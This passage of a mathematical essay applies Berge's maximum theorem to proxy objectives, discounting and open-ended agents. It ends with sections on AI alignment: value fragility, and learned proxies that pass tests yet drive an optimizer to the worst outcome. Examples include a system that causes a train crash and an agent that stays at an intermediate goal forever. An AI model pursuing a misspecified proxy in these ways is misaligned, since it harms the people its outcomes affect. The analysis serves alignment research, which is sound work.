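The best order is 20 units, for a total of 60 euros. An order of a units costs at least 15 + 2a euros, so any order above 22.5 units costs more than 60 euros. More generally, an order with a total cost of at most λ contains at most λ/2 units, whatever the current stock is. With the current stock as the parameter, the cost is therefore K-inf-compact, even though the option set is unbounded.

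This protects the shop against a slightly wrong price. Suppose it believes that a unit costs 1.90 euros instead of 2. The error in the cost of an order is 0.10 euros times the number of units, which grows without limit, so the two objectives are not uniformly close for any ε. But the error is at most 2.50 euros on orders of up to 25 units, and any larger order appears to cost more than 62.50 euros, which is 60 + 2.50. The bound from the previous section therefore applies with ε = 2.50, and the loss is at most 5 euros. The shop actually still orders 20 units and loses nothing.

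As in the earlier stock example, the fixed fee makes the cost discontinuous, so the extended maximum theorem does not apply directly. The jump does not break K-inf-compactness, because ordering nothing costs less than ordering a tiny amount. K-inf-compactness guarantees that a best order exists and that the lowest cost cannot suddenly drop as the stock changes. The lowest cost cannot suddenly rise either, because the shop can repeat its old order, whose cost varies continuously with the stock.

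The best order does jump. The shop should order enough to bring the stock up to 20 units if it is below 9, and nothing if it is above 9. At exactly 9 units, both plans cost 42 euros, and the best order switches from 11 units to none. A rule of this form is an *(s, S) policy*, here with s = 9 and S = 20.

Feinberg extends the analysis to a shop that orders every day for ever and carries unmet demand over to the next day. Future costs count less, with each further day of delay multiplying a cost by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. K-inf-compact costs, together with a continuity condition on how the stock evolves, guarantee that an optimal policy exists. If the cost of a shortage is proportional to its size, (s, S) policies are optimal whenever γ is above

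1 − (daily cost of a missing unit) / (price of a unit).

If a missing unit costs only 0.50 euros a day and a unit costs 2 euros, this threshold is 0.75. With γ = 0.6, leaving a customer waiting forever costs 0.50 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 1.25 euros, which is less than the price of a unit. The shop should then never order anything, so its backlog grows without limit even though the condition on costs keeps the best order bounded.

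The shop could make its option set compact by capping its orders. But this would change the problem, and Feinberg points out that (s, S) policies may no longer be optimal when capacity is limited.

### Adding points at infinity

Another repair is *compactification*, which adds the missing limit points to the option set. For example, adding −∞ and ∞ to the real numbers makes the set compact, so every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a number or to one of the new points. But the new points need scores, and Berge's theorem requires the objective to remain jointly continuous when they are included.

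For the runaway peak, no score for ∞ at θ = 0 makes the objective continuous. Distant options score 0 under the true objective, so continuity would require ∞ to score 0. But the options x = k also approach ∞, and they score 2 under their proxies, so continuity would also require ∞ to score 2. Adding ∞ therefore restores compactness but makes the objective discontinuous, just as adding the option 0 did for the option set (0, 1].

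Nobody can choose ∞, but giving it a score of 2 at θ = 0 would remove the jump in the optimal value. The value would then be 2 at every θ, and the best choices x = k would converge to the best choice at θ = 0, which would be ∞. However, that score would come from the proxies' mistakes, not from the true objective.

Compactification works well when distant options have infinite cost. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) proves a version of Berge's theorem for a compact option set where the total cost is the sum of a finite continuous part and a nonnegative continuous part that may be infinite. If some option makes the second part zero at each parameter value, then the lowest total cost is finite and continuous in the parameter.

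The proof uses an increasing function to map all objective values into a bounded range. For example, z/(1 + |z|) maps 9 to 0.9 and infinity to 1. This doesn't change which option minimizes the objective, so Berge's theorem applies to the transformed values.

We can use this result for the cost (x − θ)² by assigning infinite cost to the points −∞ and ∞. Continuity at these points requires the costs of distant options to grow without limit even while the parameter changes. This is much the same requirement as K-inf-compactness, and the runaway peak violates it too.

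An added point can also be the best option. If the options are the numbers x ≥ 0 and the score is x/(1 + x), larger options always score higher and none is best. Adding ∞ with a score of 1 makes ∞ the unique best option. But a real chooser can't pick ∞ and has to accept a lower score, such as 0.99 at x = 99.

### Changing which options count as close

Whether a set is compact depends on which options count as close to each other. A *topology* specifies this by listing the sets that count as open. Having fewer open sets makes it easier for an option set to be compact, because there are fewer open covers to check, but harder for an objective to be continuous. If the only open sets are the empty set and the whole space, every option set is compact, but only constant objectives are continuous. If every set is open, every objective is continuous in the option, but only finite option sets are compact.

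This choice matters most when options have infinitely many components. Suppose a foundation has 1 million euros and decides how much of it to spend in each future year, with no final year. Suppose also that the distance between two plans is the sum of the absolute differences in spending over all years. The plan that spends everything in year 1, the plan that spends everything in year 2, and so on form a sequence in which any two plans are 2 million euros apart, so no subsequence converges. The set of plans is therefore bounded but not compact, and a mistaken peak could keep moving along this sequence without converging, even though it stays in a bounded region. Feinberg and Kasyanov use a sequence of this type to show that a closed ball in such a space is not compact.

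We could instead say that plans converge if the spending in each year converges. The set of plans is then compact, and as n grows, the plan to spend everything in year n converges to the plan to never spend anything. But total spending is no longer a continuous objective, because it equals 1 million for every plan in the sequence and zero for the limit. An objective that weights spending in year n by 1/n is still continuous, because distant years hardly affect it.

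The two halves of Berge's proof benefit from different topologies. Showing that the value cannot fall requires the objective to vary little between nearby options, which is easier to satisfy when the topology has more open sets. But adding open sets makes compactness harder to satisfy, and the proof needs compactness to show that the value cannot rise. Feinberg and colleagues cite a 1998 theorem by Horsley, Wrobel and Van Zandt that uses two topologies on the same set of options, although it restricts the spaces more than Feinberg and colleagues' theorem does.

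Using a topology with fewer open sets can make the option set compact, but it also weakens the theorem's conclusion about the choice. After a small change in the objective, a new best option is still close to an old one, but only in that topology. If a foundation is choosing when to spend its money, for example, spending everything in year one million then counts as close to never spending anything.

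## Do open-ended agents satisfy the conditions?

An agent that keeps making choices without a fixed end, such as a foundation with no final year, has infinitely many possible plans. Whether Berge's conditions hold for it depends on what makes it open-ended. It may have unlimited time, unlimited resources (so nothing caps what it can do or gain in a single step), or options that nobody can list in advance, such as future inventions.

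### Unlimited time

Suppose an agent picks one of finitely many actions at each step and then receives one of finitely many observations. Its options are policies, each of which specifies an action after every possible history of actions and observations. With two actions and two observations, there is one history before the first step, four before the second and sixteen before the third. A policy specifies an action for each of these 21 histories, so there are 2²¹, or about two million, policies for the first three steps. With no last step, there are infinitely many policies.

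The set of policies is still compact if policies count as close when they agree for a long time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, define the distance between two policies as e^(−t), where t is the first step at which they differ. To show compactness, take any infinite sequence of policies. Infinitely many of them agree at step 1, because there are only finitely many ways to act there. Infinitely many of those also agree at step 2, and so on. Picking one policy from each of these shrinking groups, in order, gives a subsequence whose members agree for longer and longer. This subsequence converges to the policy that does at each step what its members eventually all do.

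The agent may also randomise. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines a policy as a map from histories to probability distributions over actions. The possible distributions for each history form a compact set. The set of policies is the product of these sets, so by Tychonoff's theorem it is also compact, provided that convergence means convergence at each history separately. The agent can even have infinitely many actions if they form a compact set, like the positions of a dial. For this case, *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites a 1975 result by Schäl that, under a further condition on the process, the set of probability distributions over infinite histories that policies can produce is compact.

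Compactness depends on measuring distance in a way that gives later steps less weight. *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2022) multiplies differences at step t by δᵗ and notes that compactness fails if δ = 1. For the same reason, the set of the foundation's spending plans was not compact when every year counted equally.

The objective must be continuous under the same notion of closeness, and discounting ensures this. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let each further step of delay multiply a reward by the discount factor γ. If two policies agree on the first t steps, their total discounted rewards differ by at most

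γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + γᵗ⁺² + … = γᵗ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, policies that agree for 51 steps have totals within 0.05 of each other. With γ = 0.999, they need to agree for about 9,900 steps to be that close.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, extend this idea to any objective that assigns a score to each infinite history. Such an objective is continuous exactly when, for every tolerance ε, there is a finite number of steps H such that any two histories that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They prove that an agent can, with high probability, learn a nearly best policy for any continuous objective from a finite number of samples. An objective that scores 1 if the agent ever reaches a goal, and 0 otherwise, is not continuous, because an agent that hasn't reached the goal after a million steps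 may still reach it later. Yang and colleagues had earlier proved that this guarantee is impossible for infinite-horizon objectives in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express such goals.

Berge's theorem applies to an agent with unlimited time, finitely many actions and observations, and rewards between 0 and 1 discounted by a factor γ < 1, as long as each reward varies continuously with the parameter. The set of policies is compact and does not depend on the parameter. The objective is jointly continuous in the policy and the parameter because the first t steps involve only finitely many rewards, and later rewards contribute at most γᵗ/(1 − γ) at every parameter value.

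As with the foundation's plans, this notion of closeness weakens the theorem's conclusion about choices. After a small enough change in the parameter, every new best policy agrees with some old one for, say, the first million steps, but the two may differ completely after that.

For example, suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, and action B at step n gives nθ or 1, whichever is smaller. If θ = 0, the agent should always choose A. If θ = 0.001, B gives a larger reward than A from step 501 onwards, so the best policy switches to B at that step. An agent that uses θ = 0.001 when the true value is 0 loses 0.5 at every step after the 500th. With γ = 0.9, those steps have so little weight that the total loss is below 10⁻²². With γ = 0.999, the total loss is about 303, out of a best possible total of 500. As the theorem implies, the loss vanishes as θ approaches zero, because the switch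 comes later. At θ = 0.00001, the switch comes after step 50,000, and the loss is negligible for both values of γ.

### Small errors over a long future

Suppose instead that the proxy's reward is within ε of the true reward at every step of every history. The proxy's total for any policy is then off by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The static 2ε bound also holds for policies, as *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) shows. Putting ε/(1 − γ) in place of ε, the loss is at most

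2ε/(1 − γ).

| γ | Largest possible total reward | Maximum loss | Maximum loss if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 20ε | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200ε | 0.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000ε | 2 |

The bound is tight. If one action has a true reward of 0.5 + ε at every step and another has 0.5 − ε, an agent optimizing a proxy that rates both at 0.5 may choose the worse one forever. *The Policy Cliff* proves a corresponding bound for the optimal value. If no reward changes by more than ε, the best total reward attainable after any given action changes by at most ε/(1 − γ).

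The maximum loss is a fraction 2ε of the largest possible total in every row of the table, so a more patient agent does no worse in relative terms. The absolute loss matters more when errors that recur at every step can outweigh an event that happens once. Suppose a company can prevent an accident that would cost it 1 at the first step. Prevention is free, but the company's proxy wrongly assigns it a cost of 0.0011 at every step. With γ = 0.9, these false costs add up to 0.011, so the company prevents the accident. With γ = 0.999, they add up to 1.1, so the company lets the accident happen.

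Lowering γ tightens the bound but makes the agent short-sighted. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) defines the *effective horizon* as the number of steps after which only half of the total discount weight remains. This is about 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and 693 for γ = 0.999. Hutter observes that every horizon is too short for some task. For example, five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

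An agent can also become more patient as it ages. One of Hutter's examples gives the reward at step k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). The weights add up to 1, so the set of policies is still compact, the objective is still continuous, and the loss is at most 2ε as seen from the first step. But the weights from step k onward add up to k + 1 times the weight of step k. Measured in units of current reward, the loss from then on could therefore be as large as 2ε(k + 1). At step 999 this is 2,000ε, the same as for γ = 0.999.

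The discount factor may be slightly wrong. If the agent uses 0.8999 instead of 0.9, the weights change by about 0.01 in total, so the loss is at most 0.01. If it uses 0.9989 instead of 0.999, an error of the same size, the weights change by about 91 in total, and the loss could be that large. Lattimore and Hutter use the same kind of sum to measure how far an agent's weights drift as it ages. They prove that a small total drift, such as one from rounding errors, causes only a small loss.

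### Waiting for ever

Without discounting, there may be no best policy even if the set of policies is compact and every total reward is between 0 and 1. In an example from Hutter, an agent can stop once, at any step. Stopping at step n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, and never stopping gives 0. Whenever the agent stops, it could have gotten a larger reward by waiting one more step, so no policy is best.

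The policies "stop at step 1", "stop at step 2" and so on converge to "never stop", because each agrees with it for longer than the one before. Their scores approach 1, but "never stop" scores 0. Compactness ensures that the sequence has a limit, but the objective is discontinuous there, so the limit need not be a good policy.

With discounting, a best stopping time always exists:

| γ | Best step to stop | Payment | Discounted payment |
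|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.547 |
| 0.999 | 32 | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| 0.99999 | 317 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 1 | none | – | can approach 1 |

As γ approaches 1, the optimal value approaches 1, the supremum without discounting. But the optimal policies approach "never stop", which is the worst policy when γ = 1. Repeatedly making an agent slightly more patient can therefore improve its results at every step, even though its policies converge to one that earns nothing.

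Something similar happens as an agent's finite lifetime grows. In an example from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, k consecutive days of work earn k² days of holiday. An agent that will live for 110 days should work for 10 and then take 100 off, while one that will live for 10,100 days should work for 100 before its holiday. In the limit of an infinite lifetime, the agent postpones its holiday forever and gets no reward.

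Lattimore and Hutter also treat objectives without discounting. They assume that the expected remaining reward shrinks to zero under each policy, and they conclude that a best policy exists. But the stopping problem satisfies this assumption and has no best policy. Its remaining reward is zero once the agent stops, and is always zero if the agent never stops. Continuity requires the remaining reward to shrink at a common rate under all policies. Summable discounting guarantees this when the rewards are bounded, so their conclusion holds in that case.

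Averaging reward over time keeps the objective finite but doesn't make it continuous. Two policies can agree for a million steps and still have long-run averages of 0 and 1. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) avoids this problem by comparing policies by state instead of by time. Its policies assign an action to each of infinitely many numbered states, and two policies are close if they agree on the first k states for a large k. The average can then be continuous, for example if the agent seldom visits high-numbered states. If the average is continuous and the set of policies is compact, a best policy exists.

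An agent can also wait forever because it keeps changing its plan. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent in almost the same stopping problem that counts only the rewards in the current step and the next one. Stopping at the next step always gives a larger reward than stopping now, so the agent waits. At the next step it makes the same comparison and waits again. Each plan is optimal by the agent's own standard at the time, but the agent never carries one out, so it gets no reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice seems to serve one's concerns but the series of choices does not.

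### What should an agent do when no option is best?

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asked when one should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes the puzzle. Drinking the wine on any date is worse than drinking it later, but never drinking it wastes it.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She wants to eat as much as possible, but cares more about staying in the Garden of Eden, and will be expelled if she takes infinitely many pieces. Satan points out that she is better off taking piece 1 whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled, and if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway and may as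 well have one more. The same argument applies to every piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

This puzzle has the same structure as the stopping problem. Suppose piece n is 1/2ⁿ of the apple, the whole apple is worth 1 to Eve, and staying in the Garden is worth 10. Taking the first n pieces scores 11 − 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, these choices converge to taking every piece, which scores 1. Eve's choices form a compact set, since each is a yes or no for every piece, but her score is discontinuous.

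Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that when no option is best, there is no single answer to what one should do. If the scores have a finite upper limit, they suggest picking a large number, which comes close to that limit. For example, ten pieces of apple bring Eve within 0.001 of it. If the scores have no upper limit, they think one can only rank the options. If God offers someone any finite lifespan, asking for two years is better than asking for one, but no request is close to best.

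A ranking distinguishes asking for a million years of life from asking for one year. If any choice is irrational when the chooser knows of a better one, both requests are equally irrational, so that standard doesn't help anyone decide between them.

Picking a large number has another drawback when the objective is only approximately right. In the stopping problem, waiting until step 1,000,000 instead of step 100 gains less than 0.01, but it requires the payments to stay as described for much longer. If the offer actually lapses after 10,000 steps, an agent that planned to stop at step 100 loses nothing, while one that planned to stop at step 1,000,000 gets zero. The bound of 2ε + η for an option within η of the best still holds, but only if the total scores are uniformly close, and without discounting, errors at each step can add up without limit. For example, if a proxy adds 0.001 for every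 step of waiting, "never stop" gets an infinite total, though its true score is 0.

The advice also assumes that Eve makes one decision about all the pieces. If she decides about them one at a time, she can plan to stop after a million, but she will then have the same reason as before to take one more. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that she needs to be able to bind herself to a plan. If she can't, and is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, they accept that rationality requires her to take every piece. In their view, she loses the Garden because she can't bind herself, and this inability is not a failure of rationality.

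They make this conclusion more palatable by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate rooms, each responsible for one piece. No adviser can affect what the others do, so each does best for Eve by recommending that she take the piece. Still, it is arguably a flaw in a theory of rational choice if it leads some people to certain ruin that they could avoid by refusing everything. Either way, the puzzle doesn't arise for an agent that chooses a whole policy at the start and then follows it, which is how Berge's theorem treats the problem.

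### Unlimited resources

Discounting may not help if rewards can grow without limit. Suppose a foundation can spend its 1 million euros now or invest them at a return of 5% a year, and its score is the discounted amount it spends. Waiting n years before spending everything gives a score of (1.05γ)ⁿ million. With γ = 0.9, each year of waiting reduces the score by 5.5%, so the foundation should spend the money now. With γ = 0.999, each year of waiting raises the score by about 4.9%. The scores then have no upper limit, so no year is the best time to spend, or even close to the best.

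*Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which learning has no natural end. A student can earn money by telling a teacher the first k digits of π, for any k. Longer answers earn more if correct but bring larger fines if wrong. The student can exploit what they know by repeating the longest answer that has been correct so far, or explore by guessing further digits.

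Arumugam and colleagues note that if rewards are bounded, some optimal policy eventually stops exploring. In a formal version with unbounded rewards, the student guesses an unknown sequence of positive whole numbers, and a correct guess of the first k numbers earns a reward of αᵏ, where α > 1. Total discounted rewards can then be infinite, so they compare policies by their totals over longer and longer periods. They prove that no policy is optimal by this standard if it always explores or ever stops exploring. They conjecture that, over long periods, the best policy keeps exploring with a probability that doesn't fall to zero. For one choice of α and the example's other parameters, this probability is one half. But they note that there may be no optimal policy for an endless future.

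Unlimited resources can also make the set of actions at a single step unbounded, as with the shop that could order any amount of stock. The set is then not compact, but Feinberg and colleagues use a weaker condition, K-inf-compactness, that can replace compactness when distant actions score badly enough.

### Options that nobody has listed

A new option can change the option set discontinuously. Suppose a traveller values an hour at 60 euros, so that the total costs of the bus, train and flight in the earlier example are 320, 240 and 220 euros. With 160 euros to spend, the traveller can just afford the flight. With a cent less, the best option is the train, and the lowest total cost jumps from 220 to 240 euros. Lower hemicontinuity fails at a budget of 160 euros because the flight is available there, but nothing close to it is available at slightly smaller budgets. An agent's skill or computing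 power can work like the traveller's budget, making new actions possible at certain thresholds.

This is a problem only if the parameter varies continuously. If the parameter is the date, counted in whole days, an invention on Tuesday doesn't violate the theorem's conditions. No other day is arbitrarily close to Tuesday, so continuity is trivial. The theorem then holds but gives no information about how Tuesday's best choice compares with Monday's.

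Uncertainty can smooth out a threshold. A new method may work or fail, but the chance that it works might rise gradually with the effort put into developing it. Gupta proves that a best choice exists in problems of this kind if the set of available choices is compact, the utility function satisfies mild conditions, and the probability density of the outcomes varies continuously with the choice. An agent deciding how hard to look for new options can therefore face a well-behaved problem, even though each discovery is sudden.

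One can also describe the options in enough detail that no new ones ever appear. For a program that can only type, every invention it could describe is a sequence of keystrokes that was available from the start. Only the set of options that someone has considered grows over time. This description makes the full option set fixed, and often finite, but that set includes a vast number of options on which nobody has checked the proxy.

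### More options, larger errors

Adding options can only raise the largest error, or leave it the same. To see how fast it may grow, suppose the proxy's error on each of n options has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let M be the largest overestimate. For any s > 0,

e^(s·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(sM)] ≤ n·e^(s²σ²/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The second replaces the largest of n positive numbers by their sum. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/s + sσ²/2, and the best choice of s turns this into

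E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln n).

This also bounds the expected loss, because the loss is at most M plus the amount by which the proxy underrates the best option, and that amount averages zero.

If the errors are independent and normal, the expected largest error is not far below the bound. It is about 2.5σ for 100 options and 4.9σ for a million, compared with bounds of 3.0σ and 5.3σ. So having ten thousand times as many options doesn't quite double the expected largest error.

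The largest error grows much faster when the errors have heavy tails. Suppose they follow a Pareto distribution, shifted to have mean zero, in which the probability of an error above a large x falls only as 1/x³.

| Number of options | Bound for normal errors | Expected largest error with the heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0σ | 5.5σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3σ | 155σ |

The standard deviation σ is the same in both columns. Someone who tested the proxy on a hundred options might find little difference between the two kinds of error, but the loss from maximising over a million options could be about thirty times as large in the heavy-tailed case.

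### Do physical limits settle the matter?

A natural reply to all these examples is that no real agent has infinitely many options. Any agent has limited energy, can't send signals faster than light, and won't last forever. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. For a one-kilogram object with a radius of ten centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

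Arntzenius and colleagues are reluctant to avoid their puzzles by excluding infinite cases, because they want decision theory to cover those cases too. But excluding them is largely correct when asking whether actual agents satisfy Berge's conditions. A fixed finite option set is compact and continuous, and any objective on it is continuous in the option. The scores still have to vary continuously with the parameter.

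However, the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. Under the limit on information, that one-kilogram object could have up to 2^(2.6 × 10⁴²) distinguishable states. If an agent could choose among that many states, the bound on its expected loss would be about 2 × 10²¹ σ for normally distributed errors.

The best policy can also depend heavily on exactly where a limit lies. In the stopping problem without discounting, an agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps should stop at the last one, for a payment of 0.999. If it follows that plan but has only 999 steps, it gets nothing. An agent that is unsure how long it will last should stop earlier. Lattimore and Hutter point out that discounting by γ is equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ of dying at each step. An agent with a 0.1% chance of dying at each step lasts about 1,000 steps on average, but should stop at step 32.

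A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length has a finite set of options. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of exactly 1,000 tokens. For any one prompt, there is always a best response, because a finite set of texts always contains a best one. The maximum length therefore rules out a possibility that Arumugam and colleagues suggest, that there may be no upper limit to how useful a response can be and a model could always find a better one. But there are so many texts that the best one may be impossible to find in practice.

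For normal errors, the expected loss from choosing the text with the highest proxy score is at most σ√(2 ln 10⁵⁰⁰⁰), or about 152σ. If true scores lie between 0 and 10 and σ is only 0.1, the bound is 15, which is more than the whole scale. The actual loss could be far smaller, since similar texts often get similar errors, and most texts are so bad that even a large overestimate would not give them the highest proxy score. But showing this requires information about the errors or the scores that the theorem doesn't provide.

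The choice itself may be even less stable, because the gap between the best text and the second best may be tiny. If 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts had independent scores distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected gap would be about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, far smaller than any error one could rule out.

In the table below, ε is the largest error in the reward at any step, and σ is the standard deviation of normally distributed errors in the score of a whole option.

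| Case | Berge's conditions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time, finitely many actions and observations, bounded rewards, γ = 0.9 | Met | Loss at most 20ε |
| The same with γ = 0.999 | Met | Loss at most 2,000ε |
| The stopping problem without discounting | Failed, because the objective is discontinuous | No best policy, though some are nearly best |
| Investments that grow faster than the discounting | Failed, because the score is unbounded and discontinuous at "never spend" | No policy is even nearly best |
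| Unbounded actions at a single step | Failed, because the option set is not compact | A best choice may still exist if distant actions score badly |
| A new action that appears at a threshold | Failed, because the option set jumps | The optimal value can jump |
| Texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | Met, without a useful bound | Expected loss at most 152σ |
| All distinguishable states of a one-kilogram object | Met, without a useful bound | Expected loss at most about 2 × 10²¹ σ |

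## Do approximately right goals lead to approximately good outcomes?

Developers of AI systems cannot write down everything that people want, so they train systems on imperfect substitutes, such as ratings of past behaviour. A hopeful argument about the result, the *continuity argument*, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training gives an AI system a goal that is close to the intended one.
2. If two goals are close, whatever is best under one is nearly best under the other.
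3. So a system that maximises its learned goal brings about an outcome nearly as good as the best one available.

The intended goal is the true objective, the learned goal is the proxy, and the conclusion is that optimizing the proxy loses little true value. The argument works only if "close" means the same thing in both premises. If it means uniformly close, premise 2 is correct, because when the proxy is within ε of the true objective on every option, choosing the proxy's best option loses at most 2ε. But then premise 1 requires training to get the score of every option nearly right, including options nobody has looked at.

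### Four ways for goals to be close

| Sense of "close" | What would show it | Is the loss always small? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores differ by at most ε on every option | A guarantee that covers unexamined options | Yes, at most 2ε |
| Scores seldom differ on options drawn at random | Tests on a sample | No |
| Written specifications are almost identical | Comparing the texts | No |
| Both goals give almost the same weights to the same components | Knowing the components and how they combine | Yes, for a small enough difference, if the score is continuous and the option set is compact and fixed |

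A tiny change to a specification can reverse its meaning. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a description of human values. This changes the description by about one bit, but it changes the objective enormously in the uniform sense, and maximising the result gives the worst possible outcome. The same note argues that small changes usually have small effects, for instance when values resemble a convex loss function and the change is to its parameters. That is right about the optimal value, but the best choice can still jump, as it does in the running example on [−1, 1], which is linear and therefore convex.

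Tests on a sample are the usual evidence for premise 1. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what such tests could rule out if they worked perfectly. Its simplest model has finitely many outcomes, each scored between 0 and 1, and the test guarantees that the learned objective disagrees with the human one on at most a certain share of them. If humans score every outcome below 1, a single disagreement can lead an optimizer to choose the worst outcome, because the learned objective may give that outcome a score of 1 and score all the others correctly.

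In one example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. Humans give a score of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one turn, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. If a learned objective matches the human scores for the first three settings but gives the crash a 1, a system that maximizes it will cause the crash. With 20 switches, there would be about a million settings, and a test of 1,000 random ones would miss a single wrong score 99.9% of the time.

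It helps a little if humans give some outcomes a perfect score of 1, because a learned objective must then be wrong about all of those outcomes, and at least one other, before the worst outcome is certain. With fewer errors, the objective can still rate the worst outcome equal to the perfect ones, and the result then depends on how the system breaks the tie.

Cross and colleagues also consider continuous scores on a compact set of outcomes. However strict the test, some learned objective passes it and is highest exactly where the human objective is lowest. It does this by having a spike too thin for the test to find. For a simple version, let the options be the numbers in [0, 1] and the true score be x. The proxy adds a spike of width w at the worst option:

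g(x) = x + 2 max(0, 1 − x/w).

| Width w | Average error | Largest error | Proxy's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The runaway peaks described earlier needed an unbounded option set, but this one is compact. Berge's theorem still does not apply, because option 0 scores 2 for every positive w and 0 under the true objective, so the score is not continuous in the parameter.

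These results show that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues admit that their spike is unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating how likely the harmful ones are would require a probability distribution over learned objectives. An obvious candidate gives simpler functions a higher probability, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions. Cross and colleagues note that a suitable choice of language can make any given function arbitrarily probable or improbable.

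### Is human value fragile?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that if someone takes an accurate description of human values, changes it, and optimises the world for the changed version, the result will be almost worthless by the original standard. In each of his examples, the changed version leaves something out. If it leaves out boredom, for instance, the best future by its standard might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

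Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that setting a component of value to zero is not a small error. A face drawn without a nose looks wrong, but nobody concludes from this that a slightly inaccurate face isn't a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, just as a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom. Systems that learn from many examples make different mistakes, and the faces they generate almost always have noses.

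The analogy supports premise 1 better than premise 2. A face generator produces typical faces, but a maximiser would look for the image that scores highest as a face, and the score may be badly wrong for that image. More data usually reduces the average error, but the thin spike example shows that the average error can shrink to zero while the loss stays the same.

Grace also argues that human values form a region, not a point. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI system's values fall inside this region, a future shaped by them is no worse in expectation than one shaped by some other human. People can also live with a larger region of values because laws and incentives keep those who hold them in check, though Grace expects this region to be smaller for more capable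 agents. So an argument for disaster has to show that AI systems' values will be too far from human ones, and nobody knows how far that is.

This is a good objection to inferring disaster from the mere fact that training is imperfect. But it supports only the conclusion that the outcome would be no worse than a future chosen by a stranger, which is weaker than the continuity argument's conclusion that the outcome would be nearly as good as possible. Grace accepts that the difference might be huge by one's own standards.

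Much of the disagreement comes from treating separate claims as one. Value fragility is the claim that when two value systems differ slightly, a future optimised very strongly for one is worth little by the standards of the other. This does not imply that people would disagree after reflection, or that anyone will ever optimise the future that strongly. It also isn't needed to explain why an AI system might seek power, since even a system with exactly the right values could do more with more control.

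The claim is also false for some values. For example, someone who wants at least a thousand trees would be satisfied with a future optimised for the number of trees.

How fragile a goal is depends on which changes to it one considers and on what the system does with the changed goal. Flipping a sign, dropping a component and shifting a weight by 1% all change a goal, but there is no reason to expect them to do similar damage. A system that maximises the changed goal exactly may do far more harm than one that pursues it weakly. Two people can therefore agree about human values and still disagree about whether those values are fragile, because one is imagining a hand-written goal in a perfect maximiser and the other a learned goal in something more like a human employee.

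### Generalisation or approximation?

Writers on AI risk who blame proxies that are accurate only in familiar cases see the problem as one of generalisation, not approximation. A strong optimiser makes the problem worse by searching for unfamiliar cases.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) builds a research programme on a similar idea. The intended goal of a self-driving car might be to drive safely and comfortably. A natural proxy is to imitate human drivers, but getting better at imitation can make the driving worse. The paper replaces this one proxy with a family of them, each with its own data, error measure and maximum acceptable error. Developers train on some proxies and test on others, which would catch a car that has only learned to imitate drivers. But each test covers cases drawn from some distribution, so passing all of them would not establish uniform closeness.

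An error that looks small everywhere can still be ruinous if the options differ by less than the error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy assigns some reward to an intermediate goal that is valuable only because it leads to the final one. For illustration, suppose reaching the final goal gives a reward of 100 but takes 1,000 steps each time, so the best policy averages 0.1 per step. The proxy wrongly gives 5 for each step spent at the intermediate goal. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward will then stay at the intermediate goal forever and get no true reward.

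The error is 5% of the largest reward but 50 times the best average that any policy can achieve. The 2ε bound still holds, but it allows an average loss of 10 per step, so it gives no protection when at most 0.1 can be lost. The continuity argument is therefore useful only if the error is small compared with the differences in average reward between the options, and the range of possible rewards can be a misleading guide to those differences.

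### When a goal leaves something out

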